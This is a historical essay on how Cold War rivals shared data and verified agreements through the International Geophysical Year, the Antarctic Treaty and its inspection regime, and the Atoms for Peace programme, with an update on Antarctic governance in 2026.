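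The Second World War had destroyed much of the data from the second Polar Year, so the organisers wanted several copies of all the new data. The United States held World Data Center A, the Soviet Union held World Data Center B, and Western European countries, Australia and Japan shared World Data Center C. *The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System* (Korsmo, 2010) uses archival records to show that the designers wanted to protect the data against a catastrophe and give researchers more than one place to consult them. Copying also meant that neither superpower could cut off the rest of the world from the data by closing its own centre.

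Countries had to deposit the measurements that CSAGI had agreed for each subject, but not what their scientists later wrote about them. Korsmo notes that the designers respected each investigator's right to publish first. Countries could also largely decide which of their observations belonged to the IGY. In March 1958, for example, eighteen Soviet officials and scientists met to discuss oceanography. They wanted Center B to hold all Soviet ocean data, but they didn't want to send abroad what ships had collected under the national five-year plan. They decided to keep both the IGY data and the five-year plan data there and handle them separately.

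According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, both superpowers counted the pieces of data they received and exchanged, and came to treat data as a kind of currency. Counting was a weak form of verification because it showed whether a country was sending something, but not what it had recorded and kept back.

Countries did exchange data, but unevenly. In May 1959, a survey for the American IGY committee found that the flow of Soviet data was above the world average in several subjects, weak for auroras and glaciers, and unsatisfactory for rockets and satellites. Center B's list of everything it had sent and received up to March 1960 included no rocket or satellite data. The Soviet side had its own grievance, because many committees outside the Eastern bloc did not send their data to Moscow. In many categories, Center B had received data for 1957 to 1959 from fewer than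 half of the participating countries.

### Satellites and the right to fly over other countries

At its 1954 meeting in Rome, CSAGI endorsed an American proposal to launch satellites. The Soviet delegates missed the discussion because they were visiting volcanoes and research institutes in southern Italy. The American committee then needed its government's approval, because only the armed forces had suitable rockets.

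The government had a further reason to agree. States control the airspace above their territory, but nobody had settled whether this control extended into orbit. If a scientific satellite crossed the Soviet Union without protest, Moscow would find it harder to object to a spy satellite later. NSC 5520, a 1955 policy paper by the National Security Council, which advises the president, cited a recommendation to re-examine the law on "Freedom of Space" in light of new weapons. According to NASA, President Dwight Eisenhower's scientific advisers favoured an IGY satellite for its scientific merit and especially because it would test this principle.

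The same policy paper recommended developing reconnaissance satellites, as NASA's archivists note in their introduction to the *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955*. The council approved the scientific satellite on 26 May, and Hagerty, the president's press secretary, announced it two months later as an American contribution to the IGY. Eisenhower's advisers were clearly considering overflight, though historians still disagree about how much it influenced the decision. The Soviet Union set the precedent for overflight when Sputnik 1 crossed the United States before any American satellite was ready.

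Sputnik was an IGY satellite largely in name. Bulkeley shows that it came from the missile engineers around Sergei Korolyov, and that the Soviet IGY committee had little to do with it. In August 1955 Korolyov had proposed to the government that they beat the Americans by launching just before the IGY began. He missed that date, and Sputnik was launched on 4 October 1957, while CSAGI was holding a conference on rockets and satellites in Washington. Many delegates were at a reception in the Soviet embassy that evening when a reporter from *The New York Times* heard the news by telephone and told Berkner, who announced it to the Soviet hosts.

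Accounts differ on how much the Soviets had told their colleagues beforehand. Walsh reports that Van Allen remembered them outlining their plans in "great detail" at Barcelona in 1956. But Bulkeley found that the head of the Soviet delegation said only that a satellite project existed, and other eyewitness accounts support this. The written outline that arrived in June 1957 was also vague. Richard Porter, who chaired the American satellite panel, listed twelve things that the Americans had disclosed but the Soviets had left out, including launch sites, tracking systems and instruments.

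The Soviets disclosed their satellite's radio frequencies before the launch. A Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published details of the signals in the summer of 1957, and a letter giving the frequencies reached Washington weeks before the launch. For unknown reasons, the letter never got to the American satellite panel, which had to adapt its tracking stations in a hurry. The Soviets would not give a launch date, probably partly to protect their prestige, since a failure would not embarrass them if nobody was expecting a launch.

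Delegates at the Washington conference also tried to agree on what countries should report about their rocket launches. The Americans proposed that each country send out a two-page form within two weeks of a launch, covering the rocket, the time and place of launch, the equipment and the first results. The Soviet delegate, A. M. Kasatkin, asked for a day to consider it, then agreed to report fully on weather rockets. For geophysical rockets, he offered information only on the experiments and their containers. The delegates left the release of raw data to whoever had launched the rocket.

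Negotiators tried again in Moscow in January 1958 and at CSAGI's last assembly there that summer, but did not reach full agreement. The chairman of the working group admitted that the existing rules were "too general to be workable". The Americans also kept secrets. Van Allen told Walsh that he and his colleagues could not freely discuss their rockets' performance or the telemetry, the system that sent measurements back by radio.

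### A discovery the Soviets missed

Its own secrecy may have kept the Soviet Union from making one of the IGY's main discoveries. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November 1957, carried a Geiger counter from Sergei Vernov's group at Moscow State University. The counter registered more radiation than the group expected, which Vernov attributed to a small solar flare. The readings were actually evidence of the radiation belts, two zones where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast-moving particles.

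Vernov's group had only part of the data because the satellite reached the highest part of its orbit over Australia, beyond the range of Soviet receivers. *Discovering Earth's radiation belts* (Baker and Panasyuk, 2017) reports that Australian scientists recorded the signals and asked the Soviets for the code to interpret them. The Soviets refused, and when they demanded the recordings, the Australians refused too.

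The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit on 31 January 1958 with a Geiger counter from Van Allen's group at the University of Iowa. Its readings were confusing because the count sometimes fell to zero. A graduate student, Carl McIlwain, suggested that so many particles were hitting the counter that it had stopped registering them. He exposed a similar counter to strong X-rays and confirmed that this could happen. With further data from Explorer 3, the group concluded that parts of space held at least a thousand times the expected radiation. Van Allen announced the discovery in May.

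Baker and Panasyuk blame secrecy for holding back Soviet science. In 1959 Time's *Reach into Space* offered both this explanation and another, that the radiation had blacked out the Soviet counters too and the scientists had not understood why. According to Bulkeley, Van Allen did not think that better access to foreign data explained why his group was first. The Australian recordings would have given Vernov a good chance of making the discovery, but he might still have misread them. Even with fuller data, Van Allen at first wrongly thought he was seeing the low-energy particles that cause auroras.

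Soviet scientists quickly built on the discovery once Van Allen had published it. Sputnik 3, launched the same month, detected the outer belt, and in July Vernov and a colleague proposed the first physical explanation of where the trapped particles came from. But the problem of the telemetry code remained. In May 1960 Van Allen telegraphed Moscow to ask for the code of a new Sputnik and offered his own recording of its signals.

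### The secret Argus tests

The United States used the scientific programme for a military experiment. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had predicted that a nuclear explosion at very high altitude would surround the Earth with a shell of trapped electrons. The shell might disrupt radar and radio or disable missile warheads that flew through it.

The government's history, *Operation ARGUS 1958* (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982), describes how the Navy tested this. Nine ships with about 4,500 men went to the South Atlantic, officially to try out new equipment. They launched three small nuclear warheads that exploded 125 to 300 miles up, on 27 August, 30 August and 6 September 1958. The planners had only five months to prepare because they expected a halt to nuclear testing that autumn.

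The Army had launched the satellite Explorer IV on 26 July to measure the effect, with instruments from Van Allen's university. According to Jones and colleagues, its main purpose in the operation was to pass through the artificial belt. Yet *IGY Satellite Launches*, an appendix to a history of the American Vanguard satellite project, lists Explorer IV among the IGY's satellites and gives its subject only as trapped radiation. That description was accurate, since the satellite also measured the natural belts, but it hid the reason for the timing of the launch.

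Most of the fleet left port on 7 August, while CSAGI was holding its assembly in Moscow. Van Allen was busy with Explorer IV and Argus, so he sent a younger colleague to Moscow to present the results from the earlier satellites.

Argus was hard to hide because it would disturb the upper atmosphere worldwide. Any country with the right instruments could measure the disturbance, and the IGY had just spread many such instruments around the globe. The planners therefore tried to conceal when the tests would take place and what they were for.

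In February 1959 Van Allen wrote to the White House, urging it to publish the results. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reproduces part of the letter in *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)*. Van Allen argued that secrecy no longer served much purpose and that a full report would add greatly to American prestige. He warned that the Soviets might otherwise do the same experiment and take the credit, and the United States would be "Sputniked" again. The Defense Department was already preparing a release when *The New York Times* said it was about to publish the story. The government confirmed the tests on 19 March.

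It is less clear whether the United States had broken the IGY's rules. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, pointed out at the time that the agreement required countries to release all their information by September 1959, so on that reading the US government still had six months left. But the newspaper added that the government had repeatedly criticised the Soviet Union for not releasing data as soon as it was ready, while concealing its own data from Explorer IV.

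The scientists stayed in contact after the affair. Van Allen went to Moscow in the summer of 1959 and gave a two-hour seminar at the Academy. Someone asked how he knew that the radiation belts were not left over from an American nuclear test. He could answer because Argus had shown that electrons from a bomb had quite different energies. Yuri Galperin, who interpreted for him, later recalled that the Soviet scientists were impressed by the Americans' generosity in sharing the data. Van Allen also told American officials, whom he took to be from the CIA, what he had seen in Soviet laboratories.

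### Was the subject harmless?

Much of the programme posed little danger to either superpower, since a rival gains little from a photograph of the aurora, but governments did not see geophysics as a whole as harmless. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes how nuclear secrecy spread to geophysics after the Second World War because the data were so important to the armed forces. Geophysical observations could, for example, help a country estimate the size of its rival's nuclear tests. In 1949 Stalin had purged Soviet geologists, partly for fear that information about uranium reserves was leaving the country. At least four of them died under interrogation or in the camps.

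High separability is a better explanation. Countries mostly coordinated rather than worked jointly. Each ran its own stations on its own territory, so no foreigner had to enter a Soviet observatory for the exchange to work. When part of a subject was sensitive, a country could leave that part out and share the rest. The Soviet committee stayed out of the IGY's work on nuclear radiation, divided its ocean data in two, and reported on the experiments in its geophysical rockets but not on the rockets themselves.

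Satellites were much harder to divide up because the rockets that launched them came from missile programmes, and agreement on them was worse. This comparison can't fully separate ease of division from low dual-use risk as explanations for cooperation, since satellites were also the most dangerous subject in the programme. It does show that cooperation didn't require every part to have low dual-use risk. Enough of the work was harmless to make the exchange worthwhile, and countries could keep the rest under national control without ending the cooperation.

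Cooperation was also easier because each country's measurements in the IGY mostly added to the total, whereas smallpox eradication is a weakest-link good. A missing station or a withheld record left a gap, but the other data were still useful. The superpowers could therefore tolerate a good deal of cheating and suspicion, and they needed less verification than they would have for a promise to disarm.

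### Why mainland China left

China withdrew two days before the IGY opened, for reasons that had little to do with data or military secrets. Chapman had wanted the Chinese Academy of Sciences to take part from the beginning. The Soviet geophysicist Vladimir Belousov led a scientific delegation to China in the spring of 1955, and that September Chapman announced that the Academy was joining. According to Wang, Zhu Kezhen, a Harvard-trained meteorologist, headed the national committee as China expanded its geophysical research for the IGY.

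Both the communist government in Beijing and the Nationalist government in Taiwan claimed to represent China, and the United States recognised only Taiwan's. When CSAGI admitted Taiwan's academy in 1957, Beijing pulled out. The Chinese side called the admission part of an American scheme to create "two Chinas" and said it could allow no ambiguity on the point. The Wilson Center has published the protest in translation. Wang and Zhang (2010), in *China and the International Geophysical Year*, credit the historian Ronald Doel with showing that the US State Department played a central role in the controversy.

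Both governments were therefore using a scientific committee to fight over recognition. CSAGI had kept governments off the committee, but it still had to decide whose academy could join, and either choice had a political meaning. Taking part beside Taiwan would have damaged Beijing's standing more than staying away, so the same concern for prestige that encouraged the superpowers to contribute gave Beijing a reason to leave. Better safeguards for secrets or a larger share of the data would not have helped.

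China's withdrawal was a considerable loss to science, because one of the four meridians that the organisers had chosen for special study, 110° east, runs through the middle of the country. The Soviet Union, China's ally, stayed in, and the programme went ahead. Recognition became an issue again in 1958. The American committee could not host the last assembly because the Eisenhower administration refused to recognise four of the participating countries. The assembly met in Moscow instead, where delegates argued bitterly in private over who was to blame for Taiwan's absence.

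## Antarctica: science, frozen claims and open inspection

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and made none, but both held that they had grounds to make one. According to William Muntean, a former American diplomat who has written a history of US policy in the region, the United States secretly considered claiming territory before it decided to advocate an Antarctica without sovereign borders.

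The International Geophysical Year brought scientists from twelve countries to Antarctica: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Mirny, the main Soviet base, stood on land Australia claimed. Some Americans worried about what else the Soviets might build. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019) lists fear of Soviet nuclear weapons in Antarctica among the reasons the United States led the treaty negotiations. The historian Peter Beck found a June 1959 magazine article headed "Red threat from Antarctica" in American government archives. That October, *The New York Times* warned against letting the Russians create "a kind of Antarctic Albania", a reference to the small communist state on the Adriatic.

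President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate in May 1958. All twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in 1961.

### What the twelve countries agreed

The treaty covers everything south of latitude 60°S. Article I reserves the area for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It still allows soldiers to support research there, because the armed forces had much of the transport that scientists needed.

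Article III continues the scientific exchange of the Geophysical Year. Countries agree to share their plans and results and to exchange scientists between expeditions, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves them some room to hold things back.

Article IV sets the dispute over territory aside without settling it. A country does not give up its claim or recognise anyone else's by signing the treaty. Nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Chile can therefore still regard part of Antarctica as Chilean, and the United States can still disagree, while their scientists work together. Countries also have one less reason to race for sites, because building a station wins them no territory.

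The claimants could no longer enforce their claims, so they could not keep a hostile power off land they regarded as theirs. Muntean explains in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* that this is why they insisted, in return, on the ban on military activity and on Article V, which prohibits nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

A dispute over Article V nearly wrecked the conference. The delegations had already agreed to keep nuclear weapons and weapons tests out of Antarctica. Four days into the conference, according to Americas Quarterly, Argentina shocked them by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion. Some scientists hoped to use nuclear explosives for peaceful work such as excavation. According to the article *Cold Calculations*, the United States resisted the wider ban more than any other country because it wanted to keep this option, while Southern Hemisphere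 countries feared the effects on their populations.

Australia and Argentina offered a compromise that would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet Union wanted to delete this exception. Herman Phleger, in his *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, recorded the Soviet argument that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. Whatever Moscow's motives, the point about inspection was a good one, because under a complete ban an inspector who finds a nuclear device does not have to work out whether it is meant for digging a harbour or testing a weapon. The United States gave way. History Today's *Securing Antarctica by Treaty* points out that the three countries that then had nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, had agreed to keep a whole continent free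 of them.

Any country can join the treaty, but only those that do substantial research in Antarctica take part in decisions. These consultative parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto. They make up 29 of the 58 members, according to *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026), a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### How an inspection works

Under Article VII, any consultative party can appoint observers from among its own citizens, but must give their names to the other consultative parties. The treaty text published by the United Nations gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". This covers stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft where they load or unload. These parties may also inspect from the air.

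Countries send their own inspectors to Antarctica instead of relying on a neutral inspectorate. The United States insisted on this right because it had found inspections with several other countries difficult during the Korean War. Smallpox eradication relied on commissions that the World Health Organization appointed, but the Antarctic Treaty had no secretariat until 2004, so rivals there did not need a host organisation to check on each other.

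Muntean led the American inspection of 2020 and describes it in detail from the inspectors' side. The United States gave the other parties the team's names in December 2019 but did not say where it was going. The team included national security officials from the State Department and the Coast Guard, as well as specialists in polar science and the environment. It notified the three stations it had chosen, one South Korean, one Italian and one Chinese, about 36 hours before it reached the first. Inspectors give this notice as a courtesy and for safety. A station could not dismantle a missile site in that time, but it could put away documents or switch off a receiver.

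The Chinese station, later named Qinling, was still under construction on Inexpressible Island in the Ross Sea. New Zealand claims that area, and the Americans did not tell it they were going, to show that a territorial claim could not block an inspection. All three stations gave the inspectors full access, and they found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Italy and South Korea had military personnel at their stations, which the treaty allows. The team's main criticisms of China were that it had not finished its environmental assessment, which it did in October 2021, and that it communicated too little with its neighbours. More communication would make the nearby American base less likely to have to rescue the Chinese station's staff.

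### Sixty years of visits

The first inspections were between friendly countries. New Zealand inspected two American stations in 1963, and Australia and Britain also inspected American stations that year, according to *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica*, a 1966 newspaper report on Papers Past.

The Americans first inspected Soviet stations in January 1964. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, one group visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations, while another went to French, New Zealand and Soviet ones with an interpreter. In instructions quoted by CSIS, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the observers to bear in mind that every country active in Antarctica had been "both friendly and cooperative" there.

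The US observers reached the Soviet station Vostok on an American supply flight that also supported joint research, and they spent the night there. The Press' *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny* (1964) reported that the flight was one of three taking US Navy construction workers and equipment to Vostok to put up a 130-foot antenna for a joint study of cosmic rays.

The Soviet Union was much less keen on inspecting others. Muntean thinks its general opposition to inspections probably deterred it, although it would have liked to watch its competitors. Russia later joined the United States for two inspections, in January and December 2012, when their relations had briefly improved. China has carried out two, in 1990 and 2015.

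CSIS counts 60 inspections from 1961 to early 2024, but its count stops at February 2020, and at least two have followed. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections* records that Australian observers visited French sites in December 2023, and the Americans inspected again in January 2026. The United States has carried out the most inspections, but totals vary. Muntean gave 17 in 2024 and 16 in 2026, even though the later figure includes a new inspection. The difference may come from how joint visits are counted. The number of inspections is also a poor guide to how many sites inspectors saw, since Britain's eight covered 138.

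Inspection coverage is uneven. Most claimants inspect mainly the areas they claim, and other places go unvisited for decades because they are so expensive to reach. In 2020 Australian observers made the first ground inspection of Russia's Molodezhnaya station since 1983 and saw two Chinese sites for the first time. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reports full access everywhere and no breach of the rules on peaceful use. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) reports that some stations have never been inspected. The clean record is therefore good evidence about the stations observers visited but weaker evidence about the rest.

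### Why Moscow accepted inspectors there

The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection in almost every other arms negotiation of the period. American officials hoped that inspections in Antarctica would be a first step toward later agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. Phleger told the Senate that the inspections would give the United States practical experience.

The Soviet Union most likely made this exception because inspectors in Antarctica could learn so little about the Soviet Union itself. Vostok is thousands of miles from any Soviet missile factory. Separability was about as high as it can be, because a country could open its stations to full inspection without exposing anything at home. Article IV had also left the ownership of the land open, so no government had to admit foreign inspectors to its recognised territory.

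Inspectors also had a manageable number of places to check. Even in 2020, 30 countries ran only 76 stations, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. Ships and aircraft have to bring in nearly everything a station uses. A visitor would probably have noticed the extensive construction and deliveries that a missile base would have needed.

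It is less clear that Antarctica had little military value, since some Americans feared in 1959 that it might become valuable. But neither superpower had yet put weapons there, and a ban is easier to agree to when neither side has to destroy weapons or give up an advantage it already has. The ban also affected both sides in much the same way, which would have limited worries about relative gains. Both needed every country to keep the promise, because a continent free of weapons is a weakest-link good, which a single country could have ended by building a missile base.

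Press and McGee credit the Antarctic Treaty with preparing the way for inspections under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Negotiators could cite it as a precedent. But the Soviet Union only accepted American inspectors at missile sites on its own soil 28 years after signing the Antarctic Treaty, so the Antarctic experience can't have done much by itself to overcome Soviet objections.

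### What an inspector can't see

China opened Qinling, its fifth Antarctic station, in February 2024. It has opened three of the five since 2009 and has submitted a draft environmental assessment for a sixth. Russia plans to reopen its Russkaya station. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do* explains that none of this breaks the treaty, because countries may build where they like if they follow the environmental and reporting rules.

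Western concern centres on equipment that could serve both scientists and the armed forces. China plans such satellite antennas at Qinling, according to CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, describes Chinese stations as reference sites for BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. It also quotes an earlier CSIS warning that Qinling may be able to intercept Australian and New Zealand communications and collect data from rockets launched in both countries.

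Inspectors in Antarctica have the same rights as they did in 1959, but verification has become weaker because the equipment that worries governments has changed. The worry then was missiles, which are hard to mistake for anything else. An inspector today can see an antenna and ask what it is for, but can't tell by looking whether it receives only weather data or also someone else's rocket telemetry. China is not the only country with equipment of this kind. CSIS recommends that Washington look more closely at satellite navigation infrastructure in Antarctica, and its list includes the American, Russian and European systems as well as the Chinese one. A rule against all such equipment would probably apply to the United States too.

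Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the American government believes China is militarising bases in Antarctica and keeping undeclared military staff there. Gray offered no evidence. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China's activities were in line with the treaty system.

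Stationing military staff in Antarctica doesn't in itself breach the treaty, but Article VII requires each country to announce them in advance. Countries now report through an online system, and by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no country reported military personnel and equipment. If Gray is right about undeclared staff, China has broken a rule that many other countries also neglect. Missing reports weaken verification because inspectors can't compare what they find at a station with what the country declared.

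In January 2026, American officials spent five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, East Antarctica. The consultative parties welcomed the inspection report at their meeting in Hiroshima that May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). They also adopted a resolution urging one another to use the reporting system properly.

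### Vetoes over fish, penguins and new members

Countries have found it much harder to agree on anything new. A separate commission in Hobart, which also decides by consensus, manages fishing in the Southern Ocean and can create marine reserves. In October 2026 it failed for the tenth year running to agree on a new reserve, and it did not revise the rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, notes growing pressure to expand the catch.

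China and Russia have blocked the reserves for a decade. China now seems to have proposed one of its own, according to *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026). Walters also found that China wants to rewrite the conservation rules in ways that resemble earlier Russian proposals. A Chinese reserve could therefore be a step towards compromise or an attempt to set weaker terms for all reserves. *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026) expects momentum from the October talks to help break the deadlock in 2027, but ten years of failure are a reason for doubt.

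The Hiroshima meeting ran into the same problem. A large majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because it is losing the sea ice it depends on. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reported that China and Russia opposed this. The parties agreed only to keep monitoring the penguins and considering what to do. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked to become consultative parties, but none got the necessary consensus.

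Countries other than China and Russia also cause delays. In 2005 the parties agreed on rules about who pays for environmental emergencies. Twenty years later the rules were still not in force because nine countries, including the United States, India, Japan, Argentina and China, had not approved them, according to the South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2025).

The war in Ukraine has damaged practical cooperation more than the treaty itself. New Zealand, which has sanctioned Russia since the invasion of 2022, has stopped working with it in Antarctica. Russia's embassy in Wellington said that a joint statement on Antarctic cooperation is still formally valid but no longer relevant (Sevryuk and Petrov 2026, *New Zealand Has Halted Practical Cooperation with Russia in the Antarctic*, in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*). Restrictions on logistics have also affected the Russian expedition.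 This is Russia's account, and a Russian newspaper has reason to blame the other side. Despite the war, all 29 consultative parties, including Russia and Ukraine, attended the Hiroshima meeting.

### Is the treaty eroding?

People who think so can point to the vetoes, the missing reports and the growing number of stations with ambiguous equipment. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition's *ATCM 2026* (2026), a statement by a group of environmental organisations, calls the pace of decisions "dangerously slow". American commitment has also looked doubtful. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the United States registered late for the 2025 meeting in Milan and contributed little. According to the Antarctic scholar Alan Hemmings, it had submitted more than a tenth of the significant papers a year earlier.

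Muntean (2026) argues in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* that the system still works and still serves American interests. He cites the surprise inspection that January, a State Department promise to uphold the treaty, and a budget in which Congress gave polar research and operations $700 million when the administration had asked for $500 million. He ran this policy for years and may be inclined to think well of it, but the inspection and the money are real. The parties have also become a little more open. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that they published the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting in under a month, possibly a record, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

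McGee and a co-author argue in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the Antarctic Treaty system is supposed to manage tension between powerful states as well as produce new cooperation, and that critics expect the wrong thing from it. They say inspections help manage tension even when efforts to produce new cooperation are going badly.

The evidence fits their view fairly well. The disputes over krill, penguins and membership are about additions to the system, which are easy to block because they require consensus. Consensus also protects the existing rules, so China and Russia cannot repeal the ban on military bases without the other members' agreement. No country has made a new claim or exploded a nuclear device in Antarctica since 1961, and countries still let inspectors into their stations. The weak point is the ban on military activity, because governments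 can no longer be sure what would count as a breach or whether they would detect one.

### Mining and the year 2048

The treaty originally had no rule on mining. The parties added one in the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement adopted in 1991 and in force since January 1998. The protocol prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It also gives countries a further right of inspection, and observers now spend much of their time on environmental matters.

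The mining ban has no expiry date, though many accounts give the impression that it ends in 2048. Until January 2048, the consultative parties can change the protocol only by unanimous agreement. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, but a change would need the support of a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991. It would then need ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all of those from 1991. The United States, Russia and China were all consultative parties in 1991, so each could block a change. The ban would also stay in place until the parties had binding rules to govern mining.

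Some countries are still interested in Antarctica's minerals. According to Daily Maverick, Russia claims credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's oil and gas, which may amount to 70 billion tons. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the OSW Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, holds that China's main economic interest is currently in fishing but that it may turn to mining after 2048. If a review conference adopts a change to the protocol and the change has not come into force three years later, any country can give notice and leave the protocol two years after that. A country that wanted to mine would first have to persuade enough of the others to vote for a change, or openly violate the protocol where any of its rivals could inspect its activities.

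## Atoms for Peace: sharing the benefits of a technology that also makes weapons

In Antarctica, the superpowers agreed to keep weapons out of a place that had none. Nuclear technology is a harder case because much of the equipment has both civilian and military uses. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which a country can separate from the used fuel (reprocessing) and use in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that splits most easily. A plant can enrich uranium to make reactor fuel, or enrich it further to make material for bombs.

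In 1946 the United States proposed handing the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international body, but the plan was never adopted. From 1953 it offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to use that help to make weapons, and reactors spread around the world.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study that looks to this period for lessons about AI, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant with military uses. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that none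 would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Governments could keep their own power stations, running on "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into bombs. Such fuel isn't possible, though experts at the time believed it was.

The consultants had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted Moscow, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months.

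The two plans put the steps in opposite orders. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its resources, while the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would keep them until later. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm almost at once. Each side was asking the other to give up something it could not get back if the deal then fell through. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, said that Moscow had only two cards, which were Washington's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted Moscow to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue.

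The public argument was mostly about the veto, but the veto probably mattered much less than the attention it got. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council.

Stalin probably would not have accepted any version. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables with Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, reports that a scientific adviser warned Molotov in October 1946 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. The proposal made the Soviet position look better, but it does not show that either man wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would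 not have given up his bomb and knew President Truman would not give up his. In December 1946 ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, it went no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown foreigners too much of the Soviet Union for Stalin to feel safe. Separability was very low here, though it was high in Antarctica.

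### Eisenhower's offer

By December 1953 the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and President Eisenhower took a smaller idea to the United Nations. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech (Eisenhower, 1953), he proposed that the main nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for countries that lacked it. Eisenhower said the plan could start without the suspicions that any attempt at worldwide inspection would raise. The first contributions would be small, so neither side would have to disarm or open its territory before the other did.

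The speech also served as propaganda. It grew out of Operation Candor, a plan to tell Americans frankly about the arms race, and Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, C. D. Jackson, worked on the drafts. One of the four aims Eisenhower listed was to show people everywhere that the great powers cared more about human hopes than about weapons.

Eisenhower also considered relative gains. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position, because its stockpile was so much larger. This doesn't mean the offer was insincere, but it helps explain why a president who was expanding his own arsenal was willing to make it.

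In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would not reduce the danger of war. He also warned, correctly, that power reactors would produce more material for bombs.

### The Geneva conference and the spread of reactors

In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from 73 countries attended, and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided. The Americans brought a working research reactor, and the Soviets described their first nuclear power station, which had started up the year before. Both governments declassified large amounts of research for it. When scientists compared measurements that each country had kept secret, many agreed closely, so the two governments had often been hiding things their rival already knew.

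The papers also covered reprocessing, which a country needs to get plutonium for a bomb. The superpowers gained little new military capability from each other's papers, since both already had bombs. Countries without bombs learned much more, and no government could withdraw a method once it was published.

The superpowers then supplied small research reactors, used for training and experiments, to allies and to neutral countries whose friendship they wanted. Other suppliers competed with them, and some had started earlier. Sarkar's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* shows that France and India agreed to work together on reactors in 1951, partly because both resented American secrecy. Eisenhower's speech therefore sped up a trade that would have grown to some extent anyway.

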